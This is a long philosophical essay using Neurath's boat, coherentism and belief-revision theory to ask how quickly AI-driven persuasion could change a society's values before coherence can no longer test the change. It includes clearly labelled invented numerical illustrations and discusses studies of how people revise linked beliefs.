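# How fast AI can change a society's values before coherence stops checking the change

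## What is Neurath's boat, and why does the pace of value change matter to it?

Neurath's boat is an analogy by the Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath (1882–1945), who compared human knowledge to a ship that its sailors must repair at sea. They have no dry dock, so they can never take the hull apart and rebuild it from the best materials. They replace a few pieces at a time and stand on the rest while they work. Neurath belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of thinkers in the 1920s and 1930s who wanted to rid philosophy of claims that no experience could support or undermine. He used the analogy to deny that science rests on a foundation of statements known for certain.

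The comparison also works for ethics, where each plank is a value, meaning a lasting view about what matters or how to act. People can give up any value as long as enough of their other values stay in place to judge the replacement. AI systems talk with very many people about very many subjects, which raises the question of whether they could leave too few values in place to do this.

### The ship in Neurath's writings

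Thomas Uebel, in the introduction to Neurath's *Economic Writings* (2004), counts five uses of the ship metaphor, in 1913, 1921, 1932, 1937 and 1944. The first comes in an article on the economics of war. In the passage, as translated in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* (Zovko and Renić, 2024), the sailors repair the ship with planks they carry on board, one after another, and so change its overall shape. Neurath was criticizing Immanuel Kant, who he thought had tried to solve problems with the mind alone and had ignored the tradition that every thinker starts from.

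"Anti-Spengler" (1921) has the fullest version of the boat image. Neurath wrote it against Oswald Spengler, whose bestseller had presented the decline of the West as a historical necessity. Neurath took from the French physicist Pierre Duhem the point that any statement about an event involves hypotheses that ultimately derive from a whole view of the world. A thinker therefore has to keep in mind more concepts than anyone can survey at once. For this reason, the sailors in the image must replace each beam as soon as they remove it, using the rest of the ship as support. In this way the ship can be "shaped entirely anew, but only by gradual reconstruction".

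Neurath set no limit on how far the change can go. A crew could reach port with none of the timbers it set out with. The rule restricts the order of the work, and it limits the pace only indirectly. If the crew knew at once whether each new beam held, it could replace one beam after another very quickly without breaking the rule. But nobody can survey the whole boat, so the crew has to test each beam by sailing, which takes time. If the sailors pull out a second beam and a third in the meantime, they are removing the support they need to test the first.

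The best-known version of the boat image is in "Protocol Statements" (1932), part of a dispute inside the Vienna Circle over the sentences in which scientists record observations. Rudolf Carnap wanted those sentences to report what is simply given in experience. Neurath replied that nothing is simply given, as McElvenny (2013) explains in *Otto Neurath's Isotype and his philosophy of language*. In his view, every observation already applies some theory, and scientists have only the everyday language they inherited, which is full of vague terms that they can tidy up but never wholly remove. "Fair", "cruel" and "decent" seem to be good examples of such terms.

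The planks that a crew uses for testing are ordinary planks that can themselves be replaced. When an observation report conflicts with a theory, scientists may drop the report and keep the theory. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, observation reports are distinguished by their stability as records that people can return to over time, not by certainty. Likewise, a conviction that cruelty to animals is wrong can serve as a test of a new view about farming without being certain or beyond revision, as long as people still hold it when they carry out the test.

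Zovko and Renić think Neurath's comparison is unrealistic, because removing a plank from a hull at sea would sink the ship, and shipwrights replace planks in a dock. They are probably right about ships. When James Cook's *Endeavour* struck a reef in 1770, the crew hauled a sail under the hull to slow the leak, and replaced the planking only after they had beached the ship. The objection is weaker against Neurath's view of knowledge, because people plainly do revise their beliefs without first suspending all of them. But it does show that a crew can safely remove only so many planks at one time, which the comparison tends to hide. That number may be very small, and nobody knows the equivalent limit for values.

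### The house, the web and the raft

Neurath contrasted his ship with the older image of a building. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) and the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes compared his project to pulling down a house and rebuilding it from the foundations. He would reject every opinion open to doubt, find something that no one can doubt, and derive the rest from that. In his 1980 essay *The Raft and the Pyramid*, Sosa explains that this fails because there are fewer perfectly obvious truths than Descartes thought, and very little of what people ordinarily think they know follows from them.

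Descartes never applied his plan for a fresh start to morals. He wrote in the *Discourse* that someone whose house is being rebuilt needs another place to live during the work. He therefore kept a provisional moral code, which included obeying the laws and customs of his country and holding firmly to a course once he had chosen it. Neurath argued in 1913 that thinking needs provisional rules too.

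The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the boat famous in *Word and Object* (1960). He already had his own picture, the web of belief, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Neurath's quarrel with Moritz Schlick, a member of the Circle who, unlike Neurath, wanted science to rest on a special class of statements. In the web, an observation supports or undermines a hypothesis only in combination with many other beliefs, so people who observe something unexpected can choose what to revise. Quine explained that the boat stays afloat because each alteration leaves most of it intact. He added that words keep making sense through a change of theory because people change their usage gradually. The same holds for values. If the meaning of "harm" changes in the same years as people's views about what is harmful, someone who asks whether the new practices do harm is no longer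 asking the same question.

Sosa replaced the boat with a raft and wrote, "Not every part can go at once." Any part can be replaced, but the crew must stand on some parts to repair others. The piecemeal condition applies this rule to values. People keep most of their values in place while they revise a few, so that they can test the revision against the rest. Sosa was describing the view, not endorsing it. He then argued that its defenders' main objection to foundations would, if it worked, damage their own position just as badly.

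Coherentism holds that a belief or value is justified by its fit with the rest, with no foundation beneath them all. Its rival, foundationalism, holds that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs and that these support the rest. *Foundations & Coherence*, an introductory essay, describes a coherent system as one in which beliefs don't conflict and many of them support and explain each other. According to the essay, both camps agree that coherence contributes to justification but disagree about whether it can be enough by itself.

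The difference between foundationalism and coherentism matters in practice for values. A foundationalist who thinks people can just see that certain things are wrong has a check on new values, besides coherence, that a coherentist lacks. But this check is only as reliable as people's moral perceptions, and an influence strong enough to change their values might change those perceptions too.

### Values as planks

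Neurath proposed that scientists compare each new statement with the ones they already accept. If it conflicts with them, they either reject it or change the system until everything is consistent again. His example of a statement to reject was that lions in Africa sing only in major chords. Logic alone seldom settles which to do, so people have to decide.

Uebel notes that Neurath did not believe science could tell anyone what they ought to do. But when Neurath wrote about practical choices, he reasoned in much the same way. In 1928 he wrote that one justifies a choice by its fit with a "whole pattern of personal life" that one already approves of (quoted in *Political Economy*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement on his economics).

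Three American philosophers worked out the method that most ethicists now associate with this idea. Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences together. They amend a rule when it yields an inference they will not accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule they will not amend. John Rawls applied the procedure to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named its end point reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. In 1979 Norman Daniels developed a wide version, in which people also consider background theories, such as those about psychology or how societies work.

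Suppose a woman believes that one must never lie. Her father has dementia, and every afternoon he asks when his wife, who died six years ago, will be home. When the daughter told him the truth, he grieved as though he had never heard it before, and the next afternoon he asked again. She judges that it would be cruel to tell him again. This conflicts with her principle, so she tries a weaker one, that one may lie to spare a person pain. But that would let a doctor hide a diagnosis from a patient, which she thinks plainly wrong because the patient has decisions to make. She then tries the principle that people owe the truth to anyone who can still use it. With this principle she has replaced one plank of Neurath's boat, and the new plank fits both her judgements and what she knows about her father's memory, which is the sort of background knowledge that Daniels wanted to include.

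Her horror of cruelty and her respect for a patient's right to decide stayed fixed while she did this, and the second ruled out her first attempt. Suppose that in the same month she had also come to think that patients do better when doctors decide for them, and that a grief nobody remembers does no harm. Then the case of the doctor would have given her no reason to reconsider, and she would no longer have seen the cruelty that prompted the revision. Her views might still have ended up consistent with one another, but nothing she believed at the start of the month would have served as a check on what she believed at the end. The German philosopher Paul Lorenzen thought people could do without the old timber, and held that a crew could jump into the water and build a new raft while swimming.

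Neurath wrote of sailors in the plural, and thought of knowledge as something people manage together. If the woman has changed her mind on three points in a month and her brother on none, he can still ask her about the doctor, and she will have to find an answer. In a society, then, some of the planks that stay in place are values that other people still hold. The piecemeal condition can fail for a convert, or for a whole sect, without failing for the country they live in. It fails for the country only when a large share of people change many of their values in roughly the same period, and too few people with the old values remain to argue with them.

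### People, AI systems and the circle between them

People and AI systems now shape each other's values. Companies train language models on text that people wrote, then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers and written principles about how a model should behave. People ask these models for advice, drafts and arguments, and some change their minds as a result. What people then write and reward can enter the next round of training. This looks circular, which seems worrying for anyone who hopes to check AI systems against human values, because the systems have helped shape those values.

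A coherentist need not be troubled that people shape AI's values while AI shapes theirs. Every check on a value uses other values, and those came from parents, books and quarrels. Schools have always shaped the people who later run the schools. Even before AI, there was no dock where anyone could inspect human values free of every influence. If each change in people's or AI's values has to fit with everything in both that has not changed, people will reject most of the bad changes, and values will improve through mutual adjustment.

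This is a good answer, but all of it hangs on the "if". It takes the piecemeal condition for granted and gives no reason to expect that the condition will hold. Older influences mostly left it alone. A political campaign presses a great many people on a handful of subjects. A close friend may influence somebody on almost everything, but only that one person. An AI system in wide use could in principle have the friend's range and the campaign's reach, and the worry comes from that combination. As an argument it runs:

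1. Coherence tests a change in values only against values that stay put.
2. AI could move many values within a short time.
3. Too few values would then stay put.
4. So coherence would not constrain the change.

"Short" in the second step means short compared with the time people need to test a new value against the others. The conclusion leaves open whether the new values would be better or worse than the old, but if they were better, it would be by luck or because of some check other than coherence. Laws, material needs and facts about the world would still restrain what people do. Foundationalists would also have their second check, if it still worked. A coherentist about values would have to say that nothing had justified the change while it was happening.

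The first premise is close to Sosa's sentence about the raft, and philosophers can dispute it. Perhaps the test is just whether the new values fit together, however quickly they came. The second premise depends on evidence about how far AI moves people's views, on how many subjects at once, and whether feedback between people and AI could shift many values together. Evidence that people change their opinion about a tax or a candidate after talking to a chatbot would be far from enough to support it, because an opinion on one policy is not a value.

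The third premise needs two quantities that neither Neurath nor Quine supplied: how many values can change at once while people can still test them against the rest, and how fast a society's values ordinarily change, since people have evidently coped with that pace. If the argument holds, the policy questions are whether anyone could limit the pace of AI persuasion and whether companies should also pace the changes they make to how AI systems behave.

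## How many values can change at once while the rest still test them?

Whether the remaining values can still test the changing ones depends on how many values are in flux, which other values people use to test each one, and whether the replacements all come from one source. A value is in flux from when people adopt a new version of it until they have tested that version against their other values and decided to keep, adjust or reject it. This period is the settling time. Nobody has measured it for a whole society, and it must vary a lot between values. People might settle a new view about swearing on television within a few years. A new view about what children owe their parents probably takes a generation, because most people who adopt it have to grow old before they experience it as parents.

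### An illustration with 100 values

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the quantities fit together and are not findings about any society.

Suppose a society has 100 values, people test each one against four others, its neighbours, and the settling time is five years. The number of values in flux is the number of revisions per year multiplied by five, just as the number of people in a shop is the number who enter per hour multiplied by the hours each one stays. Two revisions a year keep 10 values in flux, ten keep 50, and 18 keep 90.

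People can test a new value only against neighbouring values that are not in flux. If a share *f* of values is in flux and values change independently, each neighbour is in flux with probability *f*, and all four neighbours are in flux with probability *f*⁴.

| Revisions a year | Values in flux | Average number of standing neighbours | Chance that a new value has none | New values a year that have none |
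|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.01% | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 50 | 2 | 6.25% | 0.6 |
| 18 | 90 | 0.4 | about 66% | 12 |

At two revisions a year, the society adopts a value that it has no way to test about once in 5,000 years. At 18 a year, it does so about once a month. The pace is nine times higher, but the number of untestable values is about 59,000 times higher, because it grows with the fifth power of the pace (one factor for the extra revisions and four for the neighbours). The society could therefore go from two revisions a year to eight and still adopt only one untestable value every five years, but going from eight to 18 would raise that to about one a month.

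One standing neighbour is a weak test, though. The daughter whose father has dementia needed two fixed convictions to revise her principle about lying. If a proper test takes at least two standing neighbours, the share of new values that don't get one is 0.4% with 10 values changing, 31% with 50 and 95% with 90. More links would reduce the problem but not remove it. If people tested each value against ten others, the chance of having no standing neighbour at all would be only 0.1% with 50 values changing, but still 35% with 90.

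The number of values in flux at once depends on both the pace of revision and the settling time. Eighteen revisions a year with a settling time of six months leave nine values in flux, while two a year with a settling time of five years leave ten. Evidence that values change twice as fast as they did in the 1950s therefore doesn't show whether the piecemeal condition holds, because people may also test new values twice as fast. AI could help them do this, for instance by pointing out when a view they have just adopted conflicts with one they have held for years. But thinking can't shorten some tests. To learn how children turn out under a new idea of discipline, people have to wait for the children to grow up.

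So far the example has treated the settling time as fixed, which is probably too optimistic. If half of a value's neighbours are in flux, people have less to test it against, and the test may well take longer. Suppose the time it takes is in inverse proportion to the share of neighbours that are settled, so that it takes five years when all of them are and ten when half are. The number of values that settle each year is then 20 × *f* × (1 − *f*), which is never more than five, so the society can't sustain more than five revisions a year. If it revises four a year, it can go on indefinitely with about 28 in flux. If it revises six, it adopts new values faster than it can settle them, and the backlog grows until nearly everything is in flux. The proportional rule is a guess, but any rule under which testing slows down as more values change will give some limit.

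### When linked values change together

The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that changes are independent. Suppose the 100 values form 20 groups of five, people test each value against the other four in its group, and one source replaces a whole group every two and a half years. That is still two revisions a year, with 10 values in flux and 90 standing. But the other four values in each new value's group are also in flux, so the chance that people cannot test it is 100%, compared with 0.01% in the table. Even if only one revision in a hundred were part of a whole-group replacement, the overall chance would be about 1%, a hundred times the figure in the table.

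The share of values in flux can also overstate the risk. A very careful society could revise four values in every group of five and leave the fifth alone. It would have 80 values in flux, but each new value would still have one unchanged neighbour to test it against. So the share is a poor guide unless one also knows which values are changing together.

It is fair to assume that changes in values are independent when many sources with different aims each push on a few subjects. That assumption is a bad one if people take their views on euthanasia, care homes and the duties of children from the same adviser, because those views will probably fit together. Churches and parties supplied views in sets long before AI systems did, and some of the consistency in people's politics seems to come from this. *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (2023) describes a question-order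 experiment in which people gave more ideologically consistent answers when researchers brought up ideological norms before asking about policies. Many of those who gave inconsistent answers knew they were inconsistent.

### Revising one link at a time

Psychologists have a precise version of Neurath's rule. Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, turned it into an algorithm for how people learn what causes what. Three components can form 25 different causal diagrams, four can form 543 and five can form 29,281, so nobody can keep track of how likely each diagram is. The learner in the algorithm therefore keeps a single diagram and works on it as follows:

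1. She sees the result of a new test and adds it to her recent evidence.
2. She picks two components and asks whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. She judges this by the recent evidence, and takes every other link in her diagram as it stands.
3. She does the same for a few more pairs. The number varies from one occasion to the next.
4. She stops and adopts the result. If her diagram has changed, she forgets the recent evidence and starts collecting again.

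Because of the forgetting in the last step, what she learned earlier survives only in the links she has left alone. If she revises very many links at once, her diagram will fit the latest evidence but lose most of what she learned from older evidence. Some values are probably like this. A family may keep a rule against lending money to relatives long after everyone who remembers the quarrel behind it has died. If they drop the rule, they lose what the quarrel taught them, unless another rule reflects it. They risk little by dropping one such rule, but if they dropped most of their rules within a few years, they would have only recent experience to go on.

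Bramley and colleagues compared the algorithm with the behaviour of 370 people in three experiments. The participants tested devices made of three or four circles on a screen. They switched some circles on or off, watched which others lit up, and after each test drew arrows to show what they thought caused what. The connections sometimes failed, and circles sometimes lit up by chance. In one experiment, 120 online workers had to redraw the whole diagram after each test, with no record of their last one. They still changed an average of only 0.92 of the three links when there were three circles, and 1.69 of the six links when there were four. Learners who chose a fresh diagram at random each time, with each diagram's chance of being chosen matching its probability given all the evidence, would have changed 1.47 and 2.94. People who changed fewer links also scored better, though this must be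 partly because people who clicked at random changed many links and scored badly.

Across all participants, the algorithm fitted the data better than its rivals, with a typical search of one or two links. Individually, it was the best match for 85 people, but 102 were closer to a rule called "win-stay, lose-sample", in which learners keep their diagram until something surprises them and then draw a new one from the whole range of possibilities. Many people therefore seem to start afresh when the problem is as small as three circles, but this is plainly not feasible with 100 values. The experiments are decent evidence that people can learn well by revising a little at a time. They are weaker evidence about values, because each device had a correct answer and people got evidence about it within seconds.

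### Minimal change and maximal coherence

Logicians have a rule that sounds much like Neurath's. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published AGM, now the standard model of belief revision, which represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that a person who accepts a sentence that contradicts the set should give up as few old beliefs as possible. She should also prefer to keep the more entrenched ones, meaning those more useful to her in inquiry or deliberation. In a variant that Makinson proposed in 1997, she has core beliefs that she never gives up, and she rejects anything that conflicts with them.

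The model doesn't explicitly represent time. A person in it could make a thousand minimal changes in an afternoon and end up with none of her original beliefs, without breaking a rule. This would do her no harm, because she is a perfect logician who sees every consequence of her beliefs at once. Her settling time is zero, so in the 100-value example none of her values would be in flux, however fast they changed. Real people need the limit on pace because they are slow to notice which of their beliefs conflict.

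Minimal change is also hard to define, because simply comparing which beliefs changed cannot pick out the smallest revision. Suppose a woman thinks that eating meat is fine and that guests should get whatever they like to eat, and then becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong. Keeping her view about guests seems obviously a smaller change than dropping it, but it also gives her a belief she would not acquire by dropping it, that eating meat is wrong *and* guests should get whatever they like. Rott proves in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that whenever people accept something that contradicts their beliefs, no way of doing so changes only some of the beliefs that another way changes.

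One way to avoid this is to count only the beliefs that a person holds in their own right, not those that follow from them. The 100-value example assumes that such a list exists for values. But one person might list "honesty" where another lists nine kinds of lie, and they would disagree about how many of a society's values were changing in a given year. Anyone who wants to set a limit on how much can change will have the same problem.

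In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), the philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt define coherence over a set of elements, such as principles and judgements, each of which a person accepts or rejects. Links join pairs of elements that fit together or conflict. The person satisfies a link between elements that fit together by accepting both or rejecting both, and a link between elements that conflict by accepting only one. Each link has a weight, and the most coherent view satisfies the greatest total weight.

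With 100 elements there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible views. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best one is NP-hard, so almost certainly no method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore compared methods that find good answers without guaranteeing the best one. One starts with a random view, repeatedly changes the single element that most improves the total, and stops when no single change helps. Another uses a simple neural network that adjusts all the elements at once, round after round, until they stop changing. In their tests, networks with more than 400 elements settled in fewer than 200 rounds.

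The piecemeal condition still applies to the network's links, even though the network evaluates all its elements together and none of them has to stay fixed. The links and their weights stay fixed while the network runs. In ethics, people's sense of what conflicts with what depends partly on their values. For example, whether a comforting lie conflicts with respect for the person who hears it depends on what one thinks respect is. If an influence changed both people's values and their sense of which values conflict, the network would have nothing fixed to settle against.

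### When one change at a time is too few

Neurath's sailors replace one beam at a time. For values, this rule can be too strict. In a hypothetical district, families avenge killings themselves and nobody testifies in court. Fear of revenge slightly reduces the number of killings, so this arrangement scores 5 for how well it serves everything else that people there value. If families left punishment to the courts and witnesses testified, the score would be 8. If families gave up revenge but witnesses stayed silent, killers would go free. If witnesses testified while the feuds went on, the killers' families would murder the witnesses. Either change alone would lower the score to 1.

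People who change one norm at a time and accept only improvements will refuse either first step, because it lowers the score from 5 to 1, so they never reach 8. Computer scientists call such a position a local optimum, and Thagard and Verbeurgt's method of changing single elements would also get stuck there. The algorithm of Bramley and colleagues can escape, because the learner sometimes accepts a worse arrangement. If people in the district chose between arrangements in proportion to the arrangements' scores, they would take the first step one time in six. But most participants in the experiments preferred the better option more strongly. At the median strength among the 120 online workers, which amounts to raising each score to the fourth power, people would take the step one time in 626.

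It would be much better to change both norms together, and the piecemeal condition allows this. Each norm has three other neighbours, so people can still ask whether courts and testimony fit with what they think about loyalty, safety and fairness. The condition only requires that people change few enough values at once that each new value still has unchanged neighbours. In a group of five, changing two values leaves each new value with three unchanged neighbours, changing four leaves one, and changing all five leaves none.

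A good argument for fast change is that some of the best improvements may require changing a bundle of ten values at once, and a society that refuses all large bundles will never get them. A society might also benefit from an adviser, human or artificial, that can see the whole bundle when nobody else can. But a bundle that leads to 8 and one that leads to 2 can look alike beforehand, and people can't tell which they have by trying half of it. They could try the whole bundle in one village first. That takes time, and it works only if the other villages keep their old norms long enough for people to compare the results.

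### Do people's values test one another?

All of this assumes that people's values are linked, so that someone who changes one has some reason to reconsider the others. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse called such links constraint and distinguished two kinds. Static constraint is how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one attitude would require, from the person's own point of view, some compensating change elsewhere. Neurath's boat depends on dynamic constraint, since static constraint could exist merely because people picked up their attitudes from the same place.

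In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2022), Coppock and Green tested for dynamic constraint with experiments. In the largest, about 7,700 Americans read either one of four published opinion pieces or none. Each piece argued for less government involvement in one area (transport, taxes, veterans' health care or banking), and all complained about waste and interference in markets. Everyone then answered questions on all four subjects. If people who accepted the argument about transport also applied it to taxes, their views on taxes should have moved too.

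The pieces moved opinion on their own subject by 0.42 standard deviations in one sample of the public, 0.25 in another, and 0.22 in a sample of congressional staff, journalists and other professionals. But their average effect on opinion about other subjects was 0.02 standard deviations or less in every sample. *Errata*, a list of corrections to the article, puts the pooled effect on other subjects at −1.7% of the effect on the piece's own subject, with a margin from −8% to 6%. The professionals' views were more consistent initially, but their views on other subjects moved no more than the public's. Interviews ten days and a month later found no delayed adjustment.

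Two further experiments tested more closely related issues. In one, mentioning that some employers have deep religious convictions made people more willing to let employers refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, but no more willing to excuse officials from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples. In the other, about 25 percentage points more people thought inequality had grown when a graph made it look steeper, but the graph hardly changed how fair people thought the economic system was.

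This is partly reassuring about AI, because a change in one view evidently doesn't change many others, so a persuader who wanted to move 50 values would probably have to push on most of them separately. But it also suggests that people test their values much less than the 100-value example assumes. Someone who accepts an argument about railways and never asks what it implies for taxes is not using either view to check the other. If people test each value against only one other, then 10% of new values have no unchanged value to be tested against even when only 10 of the 100 are changing.

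These results are limited evidence about how values change. People may keep their values more consistent than their opinions on rail subsidies. A month is also only a sixtieth of the five-year settling time in the example. More importantly, the experiments could miss the people whose other views did test the new one. Someone who read the piece on railways and rejected it because it conflicted with something she cared about would be recorded only as a person whose opinion hadn't changed. Coppock and Green acknowledge this problem, but reply that the inequality graph changed so many minds that some of those people should have had linked views. Their reply makes the problem less serious, but it doesn't show how many people rejected a new view because it conflicted with their other views.

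The links between beliefs that matter are also hard to see from outside. In the Niskanen Center's *How we connect our political beliefs*, the psychologist Mark Brandt discusses his finding that the beliefs that go together across a population are not always the ones that individuals connect in their own heads. Those individual connections are the better guide to how people's opinions change. People may also fail to work out what follows from a new belief. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, a researcher's post on the same evidence, calls this explanation promising, and it would not be surprising given how hard it is to compute coherence even for 100 elements.

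People can become more consistent when someone points out their contradictions. Coppock and Green asked people whether they wanted smaller or larger government, and then whether they wanted more or less spending on education. Between a quarter and a third contradicted themselves. The researchers told a random half of these people about the contradiction, then asked both halves about five other kinds of spending. Among those who had said they wanted smaller government, the people who were told wanted less of this spending than those who weren't, by about 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1. Coppock and Green suspect that politicians are more consistent than voters because party leaders and commentators are quick to point out their contradictions.

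If that is right, people test their values mostly when someone else points out a conflict. Settling time then depends on how often people meet critics who still hold the old values.

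## If the new values fit together, does it matter how fast they came?

When a society replaces a large share of its values within one settling time, the new values may conflict or fit together. A coherentist can deal with conflict fairly easily. Suppose people stop believing that grown children owe their parents care, but still believe that nobody should grow old alone and that taxes shouldn't pay for what families can do. Within a few years, many old people will need care that everyone thinks somebody else should provide. People will notice this and have a reason to revise their values.

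A fast change is harder to judge when the new values fit together but nobody has tested them against the old ones. The new values don't clash with each other, so coherence gives people no reason to revise them. If coherence is the only thing that justifies values, the society seems to have lost nothing by changing so fast.

In an invented case, the people of a small country hold the usual mixture of moral views on Sunday night, and on Monday morning they all believe that people owe one another only what they have agreed to. They keep promises more strictly than before. They think parents must look after their young children, because they took that on when they chose to have them, but grown children owe their parents nothing, because nobody agrees to be born. They also think a swimmer who sees a stranger drowning may swim on. The old accept the new view as readily as the young. Nobody argued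 for it, and nobody knows why the change happened. Some philosophers have defended views fairly close to this one, so its content alone isn't enough reason to dismiss it.

### The case for judging only the result

On one view, a coherent set of values is justified however people came by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a "radical" version of Rawls's method that comes close to this. Someone who reads Marx or Nietzsche may undergo a conversion and reject most of her earlier moral beliefs. Michael DePaul, the philosopher who stated this version most clearly, saw nothing wrong with that in principle. Rawls also allowed that a person's sense of justice might shift radically.

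The best argument for this view is a comparison with an imagined neighbouring country that holds exactly the same morality as Monday's people, but reached it through two centuries of argument. Both peoples can give the same reasons for their beliefs, so it would be odd if only one were justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* has a similar example, in which two people believe the same hypothesis on the same evidence, but one of them used to hold an equally good rival and switched because the new one was prettier. If people should stick with what they already believe, only the one who never switched is justified, though they differ in no other way.

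A mathematician can trust a proof that came to her in a dream if she checks it when she wakes up, because the rules of logic she checks it against did not change overnight. If a society's moral beliefs all change overnight, its people have no such independent check. When they test their new morality against their other moral beliefs, they are comparing new beliefs with other new beliefs that already fit them, so the morality will pass.

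Coherence is also better evidence when the things that agree came from separate sources. Van Cleve's *Why Coherence Is not Enough* gives the example of witnesses who glimpse the last digit of a number plate, each with a 30% chance of getting it right. If two of them agree without having conferred, the chance that they are right rises to 62%, because people who misread a digit will probably misread it differently. If the second witness copied the first, the chance stays at 30%. Monday's values arrived together from a single unknown cause, so their agreement may show only that the cause was consistent. The neighbours' values came from many people with different lives and interests, who quarrelled about them for generations, so their coherence is stronger evidence.

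This reply assumes that there is something for moral beliefs to be right about, which many coherentists would deny. They can still say that the two peoples differ in how they can revise their values later. Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, set out to build a formal theory of belief change that takes account of a person's earlier changes. Suppose a pensioner starves in each country. The neighbours know which of their values they adopted last, what it replaced and who opposed it, so they have some idea what to reconsider first. Monday's people hold the same values but have no such record.

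### Why present beliefs get the benefit of the doubt

In *Change in View* (1986), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that people forget why they came to believe most things. If they had to give up every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would have very few left. Harman therefore held that people may keep a belief unless they have a special reason to give it up, and that when they do have to revise their beliefs, they should change as little as possible. According to Feldman's (1989) review of the book, Harman measured the size of a change by counting the explicit beliefs a person adds and drops.

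On Sunday night, this rule forbids the change, because people would be dropping a great many beliefs for no reason. By Monday morning, the new values are the ones people already have, so the same rule protects them and could even help entrench them. The philosopher Roger White objected that someone who trusts her convictions because they are hers has a motive to avoid anything that might alter them. People on Monday might close the archives, for example, because they would now see returning to Sunday's values as a mistake.

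Other views that give a belief credit simply because someone holds it, including Ted Poston's, have the same difficulty. According to Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, Poston agrees that coherence cannot raise the probability of beliefs that have no initial probability, and he gets the initial credit from the fact that people believe them. Monday's people believe their new morality as firmly as anyone else believes theirs, so it would get that credit too.

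Harman could reply that Monday's people surely have a "special reason" for doubt, because their whole morality changed overnight for no known cause. Feldman's criticism of Harman helps explain why this matters. Feldman had forgotten how he learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right. He had no such record for predicting sunny weather for a picnic, so he thought a belief that it would be sunny would be unjustified even if nothing counted against it. Monday's people have a terrible record on moral questions, since they gave opposite answers on two consecutive days. That gives them grounds to distrust both sets of values, but not to go back to Sunday's, which they no longer find convincing. They have these grounds only for as long as they remember what happened.

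Quine's version of conservatism is looser than Harman's. He wanted people to keep as many of their earlier beliefs as possible, but also to prefer a simpler system. The morality of agreement does very badly at preserving earlier beliefs but well on simplicity, since one principle replaces dozens. Quine didn't say how to weigh the two, so someone who valued simplicity enough could approve of the whole change.

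Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987), in *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, looked for an exact rule. They first considered requiring anyone who adds beliefs to gain at least as many new explanations as new beliefs that need explaining. But a person who believes *P* could then add any claim *Q* she liked, together with "*P* if and only if *Q*". Given that link, *P* explains *Q* and *Q* explains *P*, so she adds two beliefs and gains two explanations. Banning circular explanations prevents this, but the rule still forbids ordinary good inferences. If Albert tells you that Jack is a philosopher, you infer that Albert believes it and that he wants you to know, which adds two beliefs but only one explanation.

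They therefore proposed that acceptability must come from what the person already accepts or finds obvious. A new belief is acceptable if acceptable beliefs explain it, or if it helps to explain one of them. The rule excludes a set of beliefs that support each other but connect with nothing else. It wouldn't necessarily exclude Monday's morality, because people already believed on Sunday that promises are binding. The principle "All duties come from agreements" would explain that belief, and the rest of Monday's morality follows from the principle. The rule also covers only the addition of beliefs, but the striking change on Monday is the loss of so many duties.

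### What the old values are owed

The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Israel Scheffler thought that coherence can make a set of beliefs more credible only if some of those beliefs have "initial" credibility. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, point out that "initial" here means independent of coherence, not earlier in time. In ethics, this credibility usually comes from considered judgements, which Rawls describes as those people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer.

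Monday's people could pass this test, because whatever changed their principles also changed the judgements they would use to check them. If you asked one of them, in a quiet moment, about a daughter who refuses to take in her sick father, he would find it obvious that she may refuse, without working it out from a theory.

Baumberger and Brun add a second requirement. People may give up any earlier commitment, but they must be able to explain why they gave it up and why it had seemed reasonable. The explanation must also make it plausible that they are still talking about the same subject. In the neighbouring country, a schoolteacher could explain that people used to believe in a duty to support parents because there were no pensions, and that they came to think the duty unfair to daughters, who did most of the work. Monday's people would fail this requirement, at least at first, because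 on Monday morning none of them could give such an explanation.

They could start looking for an explanation in the afternoon. If they found good reasons for every change, it would be hard to keep objecting to the speed. Baumberger and Brun reject any rule of the form "don't change more than *x* per cent", and they seem right that speed is not a fault in itself. Speed matters because finding explanations takes time, and because people who already hold the new values may be too easily satisfied with the explanations they find. Someone who still held Sunday's values would ask harder questions, but everyone in the society changed at once, so they would have to find such a person abroad.

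### How different can a morality become?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of wide agreement. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends on both what he means by it and what he believes, so an interpreter can't work out either without the other. Davidson's solution, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, was a principle of charity: the interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most things, by her own view of what is right, and works out his meanings from there. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson imagined watching a ketch sail past while a companion admires the "yawl". The two kinds of boat differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use the word differently. Davidson can hope to tell which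 only because he and his companion agree about nearly everything else in view.

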